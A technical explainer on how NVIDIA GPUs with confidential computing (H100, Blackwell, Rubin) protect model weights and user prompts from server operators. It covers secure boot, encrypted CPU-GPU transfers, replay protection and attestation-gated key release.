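# Trusted execution environments on GPUs for confidential large-model inference

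## What is a trusted execution environment, and why would a large model need one?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. A remote party can check what the TEE contains before sending it anything secret. Arm has built a TEE called TrustZone into its main processors since 2004, and Intel released one called SGX in 2015. In 2023 NVIDIA made one available on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large language models. A company can now rent such a GPU in someone else's data centre and run a model there while keeping the model and its users' text hidden, within limits, from the server's owner. The industry calls this practice confidential computing.

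Trusted execution environments exist because ordinary encryption doesn't protect data during computation. Disk encryption protects files in storage, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, protects data on the network. But a language model multiplies large tables of numbers, and a processor can do that at useful speed only if the numbers are unencrypted. So while the model runs, the prompt and the model's weights (its billions of learned numbers) sit unencrypted in memory, usually on a machine that belongs to neither the user nor the company that trained the model.

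### What the operator of an ordinary server can read

A customer might run a chat service on a rented server with no special protection. The operator, who controls the physical server and its host software, runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the server into virtual machines and gives each customer one. When the chat service starts in the customer's virtual machine, it loads the model's weights from disk into system memory, then copies them into the GPU's memory over PCIe, the link between the main processor and its add-on cards. The weights of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, take up about 16 GB. When a user's prompt arrives encrypted with TLS, the service decrypts it, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and passes them to the GPU.

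The GPU works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. At every layer of the model, it computes a key vector and a value vector for each token, which the attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens. The GPU stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache and adding an entry to it at each step. Llama-3-8B at 16-bit precision needs 128 KiB of cache per token, so a 10,000-token conversation leaves about 1.3 GB of data in GPU memory. The generated tokens travel back over PCIe, the service converts them to text, and TLS again protects the text on its way out.

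The operator can read almost all of this. The hypervisor has full access to the virtual machine's memory and the GPU's, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can copy the prompt after TLS decryption and the answer before TLS encryption. The KV cache also reveals the prompt. In the first layer of most models, a token's value vector depends only on that token, so anyone who also has the weights can compute the vector for every token in the vocabulary and look for the match. An administrator or intruder can also copy the weights at any time after start-up and run the model elsewhere indefinitely, whereas a leaked prompt exposes only one conversation.

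### Three parties who do not trust each other

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a vendor page, describes a problem of trust among three parties. The model owner worries that the operator's administrators will copy the weights. The data owner, say a hospital that wants summaries of patient records, worries about the same administrators and about the model owner, who might misuse or leak whatever the hospital sends. The operator has to run strangers' code, which may be malicious and try to break out of its virtual machine into the host.

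A TEE is designed to keep the operator away from weights and data, so it helps their owners more than it helps the operator. The operator's own concern long predates TEEs, and ordinary virtualisation already addresses most of it. With a TEE, the operator can no longer look inside the customer's virtual machine, but it can still confine the machine and shut it down.

The data owner's worry about the model owner is the hardest to address, because the model owner's program runs inside the TEE and sees the prompt in plaintext. The hardware protects that program whether or not it keeps secret logs. The hospital therefore needs to know exactly which program is running and have some reason to believe that it discards the records. NVIDIA says its architecture does not cover vulnerabilities in the application. An AI company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and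 operator, so the user is the one who needs protection.

### Computing on encrypted data instead

Cryptography can close the gap without requiring trust in a chip, but it is very slow. With fully homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the prompt, the server computes directly on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the result. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the prefill of Llama-3-8B for 128 private tokens in 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366.4 seconds on one H100 for the same model and number of tokens, and its server holds the weights in plaintext, so it doesn't protect them for the model owner. Secure multi-party computation splits the prompt into random-looking shares, and two or more servers compute on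 them jointly. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds, but each run used up 160 GB of key material prepared beforehand, and the privacy is lost if the two servers collude. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 cryptographic systems and found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters. It projected minutes to hours per token for a model of 70 billion. Cryptography is still attractive because its guarantees rest on mathematics and stated assumptions, whereas a TEE requires trust in the manufacturer and its security is hard to prove rigorously (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*).

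### How a virtual machine becomes a TEE

In this report, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is one that provides confidentiality, integrity and attestation. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE can read the data while the processor is working on it. Integrity means that nobody outside can alter the data or code without detection. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the hardware and the software it has loaded. A remote party checks this statement before sending a secret. Without attestation, the other two properties would be of little use to a remote user, because an operator could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was a TEE, and the user could not tell the difference.

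SGX protected only part of a program, so developers had to split an application into a trusted part, the enclave, and an untrusted remainder. Wang and Oswald note that this complicates development. Newer server processors instead protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs without extensive changes. This is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

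Both begin by encrypting memory. The processor gives each CVM its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's on-die memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so anyone who reads the chips directly gets ciphertext.

Encrypting memory is not enough to protect a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The hypervisor normally decides which physical page backs each address in a virtual machine, so even if it cannot read a page, it could overwrite it or substitute another. Intel addresses this with a signed software module that runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the CVMs. The hypervisor must use the module to create, run or delete a CVM, and the module hides the contents of the CVM's registers whenever control returns to the host. With the cryptographic integrity option on, the processor also stores an authentication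 code with the private memory and terminates the CVM if a check fails. AMD's first version of SEV encrypted memory but did not prevent the hypervisor from overwriting or substituting pages. SEV-SNP adds a table that records the owner of every physical page, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a CVM.

The trusted computing base is the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor and its firmware, Intel's module in the case of TDX, and whatever the customer installs inside the CVM. It no longer includes the hypervisor or the host's operating system.

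### Why a CVM is not enough once a GPU does the work

A CVM's protection covers only the processor and its private memory. Disks and network cards are outside it, and they normally use direct memory access to read and write system memory without involving the processor. The CVM cannot allow this for its private pages. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research and Ohio State University study of NVIDIA's system, describes the usual workaround. Software in the CVM encrypts the data and copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory, where the device collects it.

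A confidential virtual machine (CVM) can encrypt data before sending it to a disk, which only has to store it, but a GPU needs plaintext in its own memory to compute. With an ordinary GPU, the CVM would have to put the prompt and the weights into shared memory unencrypted and send them across PCIe, where, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) points out, an untrusted hypervisor can read them. The host could also read them in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. If the GPU cannot prove its identity, the operator could also attach an emulated GPU that records everything the CVM sends it.

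So the GPU must also be a TEE, with keys it shares with the CVM, memory the host cannot access, and its own attestation.

### From Graviton to the H100

Researchers proposed GPU TEEs several years before anyone could buy one. Graviton, which Volos and colleagues published in 2018, put the protection in the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the host. Normally the GPU driver, part of the host's software, allocates the GPU's memory among programs. Graviton sent every allocation through the command processor instead and gave the user a secure channel to the GPU, which made a TEE on the main processor unnecessary. HIX, which Jang and colleagues published in 2019, instead moved the controlling parts of the driver into an extended SGX enclave on the main processor. It also stopped the operating system from redirecting the addresses through which software controls the GPU.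 Data in GPU memory stayed in plaintext, and Gu and colleagues add that HIX had no defence against hardware attacks on PCIe.

Neither became a product. Both required hardware changes that outsiders could not make, and their designers tested them on emulated systems. Some later projects needed no new hardware. Honeycomb (2023), for instance, analyses a GPU program before loading it, to confirm that the program will stay within its own enclave.

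NVIDIA's approach to protecting GPU computation grew out of copy protection for films. Its GPUs already had a protected region of memory from which a secured display engine could send decoded frames to the screen. Any other engine that read from the region would fault if it tried to write outside it. Some NVIDIA engineers wondered whether the same mechanism could protect a computation, and on the Ampere generation of chips it partly could. New firmware set up an enclave in GPU memory. Only a security microcontroller could copy data out of the enclave, and it encrypted whatever it copied. NVIDIA called this Ampere Protected Memory and offered it with Microsoft as a private preview on the Azure cloud. It could keep data confidential, but not code, and it protected the integrity of neither. A hostile host could therefore interfere with the computation and cause wrong answers, so Ampere Protected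 Memory is not a TEE under the definition above.

The H100, from the Hopper generation that followed, has the missing parts, although the engineers asked for them late in the chip's development. NVIDIA released the feature in early access in July 2023, and Gu and colleagues describe it as the first commercial system of its kind. In what this report calls confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from part of its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the CVM. The server also needs a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP and a hypervisor that supports them, because the GPU driver must run in a protected environment.

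### What the protection is supposed to withstand

Any claim that such a system is secure depends on what its designers assume an attacker can do. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the server's boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, and may have physical access to the machine. The attacker can read the host's system memory, and can watch and tamper with the traffic between processor and GPU. They may also install different firmware on the GPU, reassign it from one CVM to another, or pull the card out of the server and put it back. A dishonest cloud provider could do all of this, and so could an intruder who had taken over its administrators' accounts.

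Denial-of-service attacks are out of scope because an operator can always switch the server off or decline to run the job. Attacks that involve opening the chip package are also out of scope. The H100's main memory sits inside the same package as the processor, and the GPU leaves it unencrypted, although Wang and Oswald list it as encrypted in their survey. NVIDIA's claim that data and models stay encrypted "throughout execution" is therefore too strong. The packaging protects the plaintext in that memory from a physical attacker, who would have to cut through dense layers of material to reach the connections, with a high chance of destroying the chip. Graviton's designers also relied on packaging in 2018. This is reasonable against a curious technician, but against a state with a well-equipped laboratory and chips to spare, it rests on an assumption about cost and skill, with no cryptographic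 guarantee.

Security depends at least as much on the CVM as on the GPU. The CVM holds the prompts and the model weights before they go to the GPU, and it has full rights to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the CVM has effectively broken the GPU's protection too. Gu and colleagues list twelve papers that report security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, ten of them from 2024 or later.

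## How does a GPU keep weights and prompts hidden from the server's owner?

The operator of a confidential server owns the GPU, installs it and turns on confidential mode. All data sent between the customer's CVM and the GPU crosses memory and wiring the operator controls. So before any weights or prompts arrive, the GPU has to start in a known state, block the host from accessing its memory and agree on encryption keys with the CVM.

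NVIDIA has published white papers about this process, but most of the firmware is closed. The most detailed outside account comes from Gu and colleagues, who added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers, intercepted calls from its closed libraries and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an AMD server, and had to infer what the closed code does.

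### Starting the GPU

To turn on confidential mode, the operator sets a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resets the GPU. According to Nertney (2023), in the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it. The lock is meant to stop a cold-boot attack, in which someone restarts a machine and reads whatever the last user left in memory. NVIDIA says the firmware also clears the registers, and that it sets up a firewall before enabling the PCIe link. If an operator left the mode off, the customer would find out from attestation before sending anything secret.

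Three microcontrollers on the H100 handle most of the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from code fixed in the chip and checks the firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and negotiates encryption keys with the driver. SEC2 verifies and decrypts what the CVM sends to it and wipes GPU memory, but it can't encrypt. According to an NVIDIA forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the chain of trust runs roughly from an external controller, if the board has one, to FSP, then GSP, then SEC2.

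At each stage of a secure boot, code that has already passed a check verifies NVIDIA's digital signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, so the GPU won't run firmware that an operator has altered. The signature proves that NVIDIA produced the firmware, but the firmware may still have bugs or be a different version from the one the customer wanted. The customer therefore still needs attestation to check the version.

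The GSP's firmware normally ships with the NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the CVM. Gu and colleagues traced how the firmware gets onto the chip. The driver puts a small first-stage program and a much larger resource manager in unprotected system memory. It then sends the FSP a message with the first-stage program's address, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the program, verifies the signature and lets it run. The first-stage program allocates GPU memory, copies the resource manager there, checks it and starts it. Copying each file before checking it prevents the host, which can alter unprotected memory at any time, from swapping the file between the check and the copy.

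Some of the sequence remains undocumented. In a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference, the speakers said that the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as doing both. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which processor does these jobs. They argue that it makes no difference to security, because both processors belong to the trusted computing base. That's fair if both work correctly, but anyone looking for a flaw would want to know which one to examine. Outsiders also can't observe the handover from the GSP to SEC2, because it takes place inside the chip.

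### Closing the GPU to the host

A PCIe device exposes parts of itself to the host through windows of memory addresses called base address registers (BARs). On an H100 running in normal mode, an administrator can use these windows to read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, which hold its settings and status. In confidential mode, the firewall blocks access to most of the GPU's memory, which is protected, and leaves a small part open to the host.

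The firewall also hides most of the control registers, but some stay visible because the operator still has to manage the card. NVIDIA doesn't publish a full description of the registers, so Gu and colleagues measured how many remained visible. They wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, for 4,194,304 reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads, or about 333,000 fields, returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and 1,042 fields returned any other value.

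That is a large reduction, but the scan can't show that the remaining fields are harmless. Gu and colleagues don't know what most of the 1,042 fields do, and they want NVIDIA to explain why each has to stay visible. A zero could mean either that a register is hidden or that no register exists at that address. The program only read the registers, so it didn't test which ones the host can still write to.

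Server administrators could also reach a GPU through the management controller, a small separate computer in most servers that lets technicians inspect and repair the machine remotely. In confidential mode, the H100 gives this controller only basic information about the card's health. It also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, since someone could use the counters to infer what a program is doing. Developers need those counters to tune their software, so NVIDIA provides a developer mode that turns them back on. Nertney describes this mode as full confidential mode with a few data paths open for the tools, while NVIDIA's blog post on the H100 describes it as a partial mode "with security protections disabled". Customers with real secrets should make sure the GPU isn't in developer mode.

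A program on the GPU could otherwise expose secrets to the host by copying them into unprotected memory. To prevent this, once a compute engine, the part of the GPU that does the arithmetic, has accessed protected memory, the hardware blocks it from accessing anything outside. Any attempt to do so causes a fault, much as in NVIDIA's earlier copy protection for films. Of the engines that a customer's program can use, only the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU, may write protected data outside, and the hardware encrypts that data before it leaves.

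### The handshake and the 44 keys

The firewall blocks both the host and the CVM from accessing protected memory directly, so the CVM and GPU need an encrypted channel. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM sets one up with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and starting encrypted sessions with them. The GSP handles the GPU's side.

The driver and the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a master secret. Each picks a secret number, sends the other a value computed from it, and combines its own number with the value it receives. Both get the same result, the master secret, which someone who records the two exchanged values can't feasibly work out. However, the host carries these messages, so it could try to run a separate exchange with each side and read the traffic as it passes it along. Diffie-Hellman alone can't prevent this, so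 the driver also has to confirm that it is talking to a genuine GPU, which is part of attestation.

From the master secret, the driver and the GPU derive the session keys that protect their traffic. Gu and colleagues found 44 of them.

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers in each direction (2), reports of two kinds of memory fault (2) |
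| SEC2 | 6 | One encryption key and one signing key each for applications, kernel drivers and memory wiping |
| Eight copy engines | 32 | Four keys per engine: transfers to and from the GPU, for applications and for kernel drivers |

The two directions use different keys, probably because of how the cipher, AES-GCM, works. For every message, AES-GCM combines the key with a number called an initialization vector (IV). If the same key and IV encrypt two different messages, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts and learn how the messages differ. The CVM and the GPU each number their own messages, so if they shared one key, message 500 from the CVM and message 500 from the GPU might use the same key and IV. Separate keys prevent this, and they also prevent the host from sending one of the CVM's own messages back to it as if it had come from the GPU.

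The split between application and kernel keys limits the damage from a break-in inside the CVM. Programs use the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform. Part of CUDA runs in the same process as the application and gets its keys from the kernel driver. The kernel drivers have separate keys for more powerful operations, such as changing the tables that map GPU memory. An attacker who exploited a bug in the chat service could steal the application's keys, and probably the prompts, but wouldn't automatically get the kernel's keys.

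NVIDIA has kept adjusting this scheme. Earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with SEC2's general kernel key, but newer ones have a dedicated pair of keys for them. Gu and colleagues found that the encryption key in that pair is not yet used.

### Following a block of weights into the GPU

Suppose a chat service in the CVM is loading Llama-3-8B. One of the model's weight matrices is 4,096 by 4,096, so at two bytes per weight it takes up 32 MiB. The service has put this matrix in the CVM's private memory and now has to send it to the GPU.

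1. The service calls CUDA's usual copy function. It needs no special code, because the CUDA library detects that confidential mode is on, as *PipeLLM* (2024) explains.

2. The library divides the table into pieces that fit the staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the size of these pieces on a B200, a newer NVIDIA chip. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services. They counted 17,505 decryption calls for 8.44 GiB of data coming back from the GPU, or about 517 KB per call. With pieces of that size, the 32 MiB table would need 65.

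3. The library encrypts a piece with the application key for transfers to the GPU, using the next IV. AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key, the IV and the ciphertext.

4. The library places the ciphertext and tag in the staging buffer. The operator can read this buffer, copy it or change it.

5. A copy engine fetches the contents of the buffer over PCIe.

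6. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key and its own IV. If the two tags match, it decrypts the piece into protected GPU memory. If even one bit of the ciphertext has changed, the tags differ and the transfer fails with an error.

7. The compute engines read the weights as plaintext and use them as they would on any other GPU.

Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, but they couldn't see inside the CUDA library. They therefore had to infer exactly how each key is used in these steps. NVIDIA's white papers describe the same route in less detail.

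The copy engine also needs a command telling it what to copy, and a hostile host might try to change that command. Normally the driver writes lists of commands in system memory, where the GPU reads them. In confidential mode, the queues that manage these lists should be in protected GPU memory. But the driver can't write to protected memory itself, so it needs some way to create the first queues.

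Gu and colleagues worked out how one part of the system, NVIDIA's unified memory driver, protects the commands it sends to the GPU. This driver moves data between system memory and GPU memory automatically. At start-up, it signs a fixed list of commands and leaves it in shared memory. SEC2 checks the signature and runs the commands, which set up 16 pairs of queues inside protected memory. After that, the driver encrypts each new list of commands, and one of the queues brings the list into protected memory, decrypts it there and runs it. Gu and colleagues expect CUDA to protect the application's own commands in a similar way, but they couldn't confirm it.

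The user's prompt follows the same path as the weights. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 40 KB at four bytes per token, so it fits in a single piece. During prefill, the GPU writes the KV cache to its protected memory, and the cache normally stays there.

When the GPU has computed the next token, a copy engine encrypts it with the key for GPU-to-CPU transfers and writes the ciphertext and tag to the staging buffer. The CUDA library verifies and decrypts the token inside the CVM. The service then turns it into text and sends it to the user over TLS. The operator can see when the GPU returns data but can't read the token.

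### How counters stop replayed messages

The operator could record a valid encrypted message and put it back in the staging buffer later. The tag wouldn't reveal this, because the ciphertext and tag would both be genuine. If the GPU accepted the message, the operator could overwrite one block of weights with another or feed an old prompt back into the model.

The IVs prevent this because they work as counters. The CVM and the GPU agree on a starting value when the session begins, and each adds one after every transfer. In the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) stress that the receiver uses its own counter and never takes the IV from the incoming message.

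Suppose both counters are at 500. The CVM encrypts a block of weights with IV 500 and moves its counter to 501. The copy engine decrypts the block with IV 500 and also moves to 501. If the operator puts the old ciphertext back in the buffer, the copy engine checks it with IV 501, but the CVM made the tag with IV 500, so the check fails. It would also fail if the operator dropped a message or swapped two, because the counters would no longer match. The operator can therefore interrupt a transfer, but can't change what arrives without being detected.

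Changing the IV also makes the same text produce different ciphertext each time. If the IV stayed the same, an operator could tell when a user sent the same prompt twice.

An IV has 96 bits, which allows about 7.9 × 10²⁸ values. Loading all 16 GB of Llama-3-8B in 517 KB pieces would use about 31,000 of them. NVIDIA's software replaces a key before its IVs run out. IV reuse is a more practical difficulty, because several queues can share one copy engine and its keys while each keeps its own counters. The software has to make sure that no two queues ever use the same IV with the same key. The counters protect only encrypted messages, and Gu and colleagues found that some control information still crosses shared memory unencrypted.

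When the customer has finished, the operator resets the GPU, which destroys the temporary session keys and wipes the memory before anyone else can use it. An operator who skipped the reset and attached the GPU to a different virtual machine would gain little, because the new driver wouldn't have the old keys and the GPU doesn't allow a second SPDM handshake without a reset. Customers also lose the keys if the driver shuts down while the GPU is idle, so NVIDIA requires a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

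### Plaintext inside the package

The weights, the prompt and the KV cache are plaintext once they reach protected GPU memory, which is part of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the chip package. NVIDIA relies on that packaging to protect the memory from what it calls, in its H100 blog post, "everyday physical attack tools", such as recording devices that an attacker can fairly easily put between a server and its PCIe card.

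Leaving HBM unencrypted also avoids repeated decryption. The GPU reads almost all of the model's weights to generate each token, so with encrypted HBM it would have to decrypt about 16 GB at every decode step for Llama-3-8B. The H100 instead decrypts the weights once, when the service loads the model. NVIDIA says that the GPU's computing speed and memory bandwidth are the same in confidential mode as in ordinary mode, and that the overhead comes from communication with the CVM.

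The design leaves the GPU with one less layer of protection than the CVM. Someone who gets around the access controls on a CVM's private memory still finds only ciphertext, while someone who gets past the H100's firewall can read the weights in plaintext.

It is unclear whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, changes this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) claims that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts its HBM. But in NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs and a new way to encrypt PCIe traffic without listing HBM encryption. Unless NVIDIA confirms it, it is safer to assume that data in a Blackwell GPU's memory is plaintext too.

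### What changes with Blackwell and Rubin

The sources disagree about how Blackwell boots. Gu and colleagues concluded from NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards, which they took as a sign that NVIDIA was moving early security work from the FSP to SEC2. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes booting through the FSP on both Hopper and Blackwell. A patch by NVIDIA engineer John Hubbard for Nova, a newer open-source GPU driver for Linux, also uses the FSP to start the GSP on both generations, and uses SEC2 only for older chips.

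These accounts can both be true, since Gu and colleagues say only that Blackwell *can* use SEC2. But the Nova code and documentation show that the FSP route still works, so Blackwell hasn't simply replaced it. The changes that the Nova developers describe are small. The message that starts the GSP uses format version 2 instead of version 1 (Hubbard, 2026), and the signature is a different size (Hubbard, 2025). Outsiders have had little official material to work from. Kernel developers, including Alexandre Courbot (2026), were still reviewing the FSP documentation in June 2026.

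Removing the staging buffer would be a bigger change. Blackwell supports two standards that together make this possible. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a CVM accept a device into its protected environment after checking it. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. With both, the GPU could read and write the CVM's private memory directly, and software would not have to encrypt each piece of data and copy it into shared memory. The main processor must also support the standards, and any PCIe switch between it and the GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through.

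Gu and colleagues see a security benefit in this direct route, because developers of the current system have to decide which data to encrypt and can overlook some of it. But it would also make the CVM depend more heavily on the GPU's firmware. A faulty or compromised GPU can currently reach only the memory pages that the CVM shares, but it could then reach private pages as well.

So far, the staging buffer remains in use. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list it for single-GPU confidential mode on the B200. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and more is planned for later releases. Asad and Grunseid still found the driver using staging buffers when they tested B200 GPUs for their June 2026 paper.

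Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing to a whole rack, and NVIDIA calls it the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment". According to NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs in one security domain. A CVM on this system would therefore run on an NVIDIA CPU, whereas Hopper systems rely on Intel or AMD CPUs. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

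On the product page, NVIDIA promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states". This could mean that Rubin encrypts its HBM or that it uses a firewall like the H100's. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. That protects data moving between chips, but the data may still be unencrypted in GPU memory. NVIDIA mostly describes how much of the rack is protected and doesn't explain whether Rubin keeps the H100's boot chain and key scheme.

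## How can a remote user check the machine before sending a secret?

A customer can't tell from a chat service's answers whether confidential mode is off or the server is using an emulated GPU. Attestation can reveal both problems. The GPU and the main processor each supply signed evidence, and a program called a verifier checks both pieces before anyone sends a secret.

### What the GPU signs

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent secret key into each GPU, called the device identity key. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes, so a GPU that loads different firmware should end up with a different attestation key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key, and the device identity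 key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Gu and colleagues also traced how the verifier then collects and checks five certificates. Two come from the GPU, for its attestation key and its device identity key. The other three come from the NVIDIA driver, for the NVIDIA authority that provisions the chips, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root key. Each key in the chain signs the certificate below it. A compromised driver could supply a false root to make a false chain look valid, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key has leaked.

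The verifier then requests the report and sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, with the request. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions. These files have their own signatures and certificates. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier also puts a nonce in its revocation requests for the VBIOS file's certificates, so that nobody can replay an answer from before a revocation. If a measurement in the report doesn't match an allowed value, the GPU fails the check. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

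The "driver" measurements in these files cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that GPU attestation still passed with a modified NVIDIA kernel driver, and a reply gave this explanation. The driver negotiates the session keys, so a modified one could give them to the operator. Only attestation of the CVM can protect against this.

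### What the CPU signs

Intel calls its signed statement about a CVM a quote, and AMD calls its version an attestation report. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, lists what a TDX quote contains. One 48-byte field holds a hash of the CVM's initial contents, and another holds a hash of Intel's TDX module. A flag shows whether the CVM is running in debug mode, which lets the host read its private memory.

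Four more registers record software that loads after the CVM starts. A program can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, by a rule that replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement together:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement)

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. As long as each program measures the next one before starting it, a malicious program can't remove its own entry afterwards.

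On Intel machines, a small Intel enclave signs the quote with a key that Intel has certified. On AMD machines, security firmware signs the report with a key derived from the chip's secrets and the firmware version, and the verifier can fetch the matching certificates from AMD. Both formats include a 64-byte field for the CVM's software to fill in. The processor signs the field's contents without interpreting them, so the software can use it to attach a nonce or a public key to the quote or report.

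### From two results to one key

The verifier can check the GPU locally, from inside the CVM. Its result can be trusted only if the CVM can, so a remote customer has to check the CPU's evidence first to confirm that the CVM is running the right verifier and driver. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running containers on confidential machines, therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

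The customer can also have a remote service check the machine. NVIDIA runs one that checks the GPU report together with the CPU measurements. Intel's service verifies the TDX quote itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, so a customer who chooses Intel still depends on NVIDIA. Kostal and colleagues propose a common format for the combined result, so that customers don't have to interpret a different format from each service. Under their proposal, the customer should release a secret only if every component passes.

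For a model owner, the secret is usually the key that decrypts the weights. The operator can store the encrypted weights but can't read them. In NVIDIA's reference design, an agent inside the CVM sends hardware evidence to a key broker and requests the decryption key. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which checks it against reference measurements and the model owner's policy, and may delegate part of the check to NVIDIA or Intel. If the evidence passes, the agent receives a token, which it exchanges for the key. The CVM then decrypts the weights in its private memory.

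The operator carries all these messages, so it could read the decryption key if the broker sent it unencrypted. Kostal and colleagues' format therefore includes a temporary public key from the CVM. The broker encrypts the decryption key with this public key, so only software holding the matching private key can recover it.

### An example policy

Suppose a company has trained Llama-3-8B further on medical text and licenses the result to a hospital. The hospital runs the model on a rented server with an H100 and an Intel processor. The company supplies encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key on its own broker. Its policy might look like this, with an invented image hash:

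| Policy line | Required value | Substitution it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | NVIDIA H100 with a valid, unrevoked certificate chain | An emulated GPU that records everything the CVM sends it |
| Firmware version | VBIOS 96.00.74.00.1A, with all GPU measurements matching NVIDIA's references | Old firmware that has a genuine NVIDIA signature and a known flaw |
| Confidential mode | On | A genuine H100 in ordinary mode, whose memory the host can read |
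| Debug | Off for both the CVM and the GPU | The approved software, started in a mode that opens it to the host |
| CVM image hash | 5c1e…a907 | An image with an altered driver, or a serving program that copies the weights to disk |
| Freshness value | The nonce that the broker sent for this request | A good report that the operator recorded before altering the machine |

A real policy would also set minimum CPU firmware versions, since Intel and AMD fix security flaws through updates. Each update to the CVM image changes its hash, so the company has to approve the new hash before the hospital installs the update. Otherwise, the broker will withhold the key and the service won't start.

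A matching hash doesn't protect the weights if the approved image is badly configured. If the image allows remote logins, an administrator with a password can log in and copy the weights, and every check in the table will still pass. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example configuration with remote login disabled and no administrator shell. The model provider or platform owner has to register the image's hash before the broker releases production keys.

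The hash also has to cover the program that uses the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of its own system, describes how one CVM may run many containers, which are separately packaged programs, and some may start long after launch. Two different containers in that CVM would have the same launch measurements, so either could fetch the other's keys under a policy based only on those measurements. Confidential AI therefore gives each workload an identity that depends on its image and start-up arguments. An operator who started the right program with different arguments would get the encrypted weights but no key.

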